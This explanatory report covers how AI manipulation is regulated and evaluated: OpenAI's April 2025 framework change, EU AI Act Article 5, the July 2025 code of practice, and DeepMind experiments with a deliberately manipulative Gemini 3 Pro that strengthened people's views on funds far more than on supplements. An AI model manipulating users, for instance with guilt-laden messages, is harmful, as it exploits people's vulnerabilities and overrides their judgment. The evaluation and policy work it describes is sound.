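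OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, but the company removed it in the April 2025 revision. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. It now treats persuasion as a question of what a model should be allowed to do, rather than as a capability that could delay the model's release.

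Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That requirement would probably exclude the guilt-laden message about the near miss from the ban. The law also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which raises the question of what purpose means for a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests looking for a systematic pattern of manipulation to cause an outcome, rather than isolated incidents.

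A separate, voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such assessments should not wait for evidence of harmful outcomes, because developers can observe what a model writes before its release but not what will happen to its users. An attempt at manipulation can also wrong people even if it fails.

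Words such as "substantially" and "significant" leave evaluators to decide how large an effect must be and what to compare it with. DeepMind's experiments compared talking to a manipulative version of Gemini 3 Pro with reading cards that contained a few invented reviews. In finance, where the topic was funds, the odds that someone's view strengthened were 4.8 times as high with the model as with the cards. In health, where the topic was supplements, they were only 1.04 times as high. The model would therefore look much more manipulative in an evaluation that tested only funds than in one that tested only supplements.
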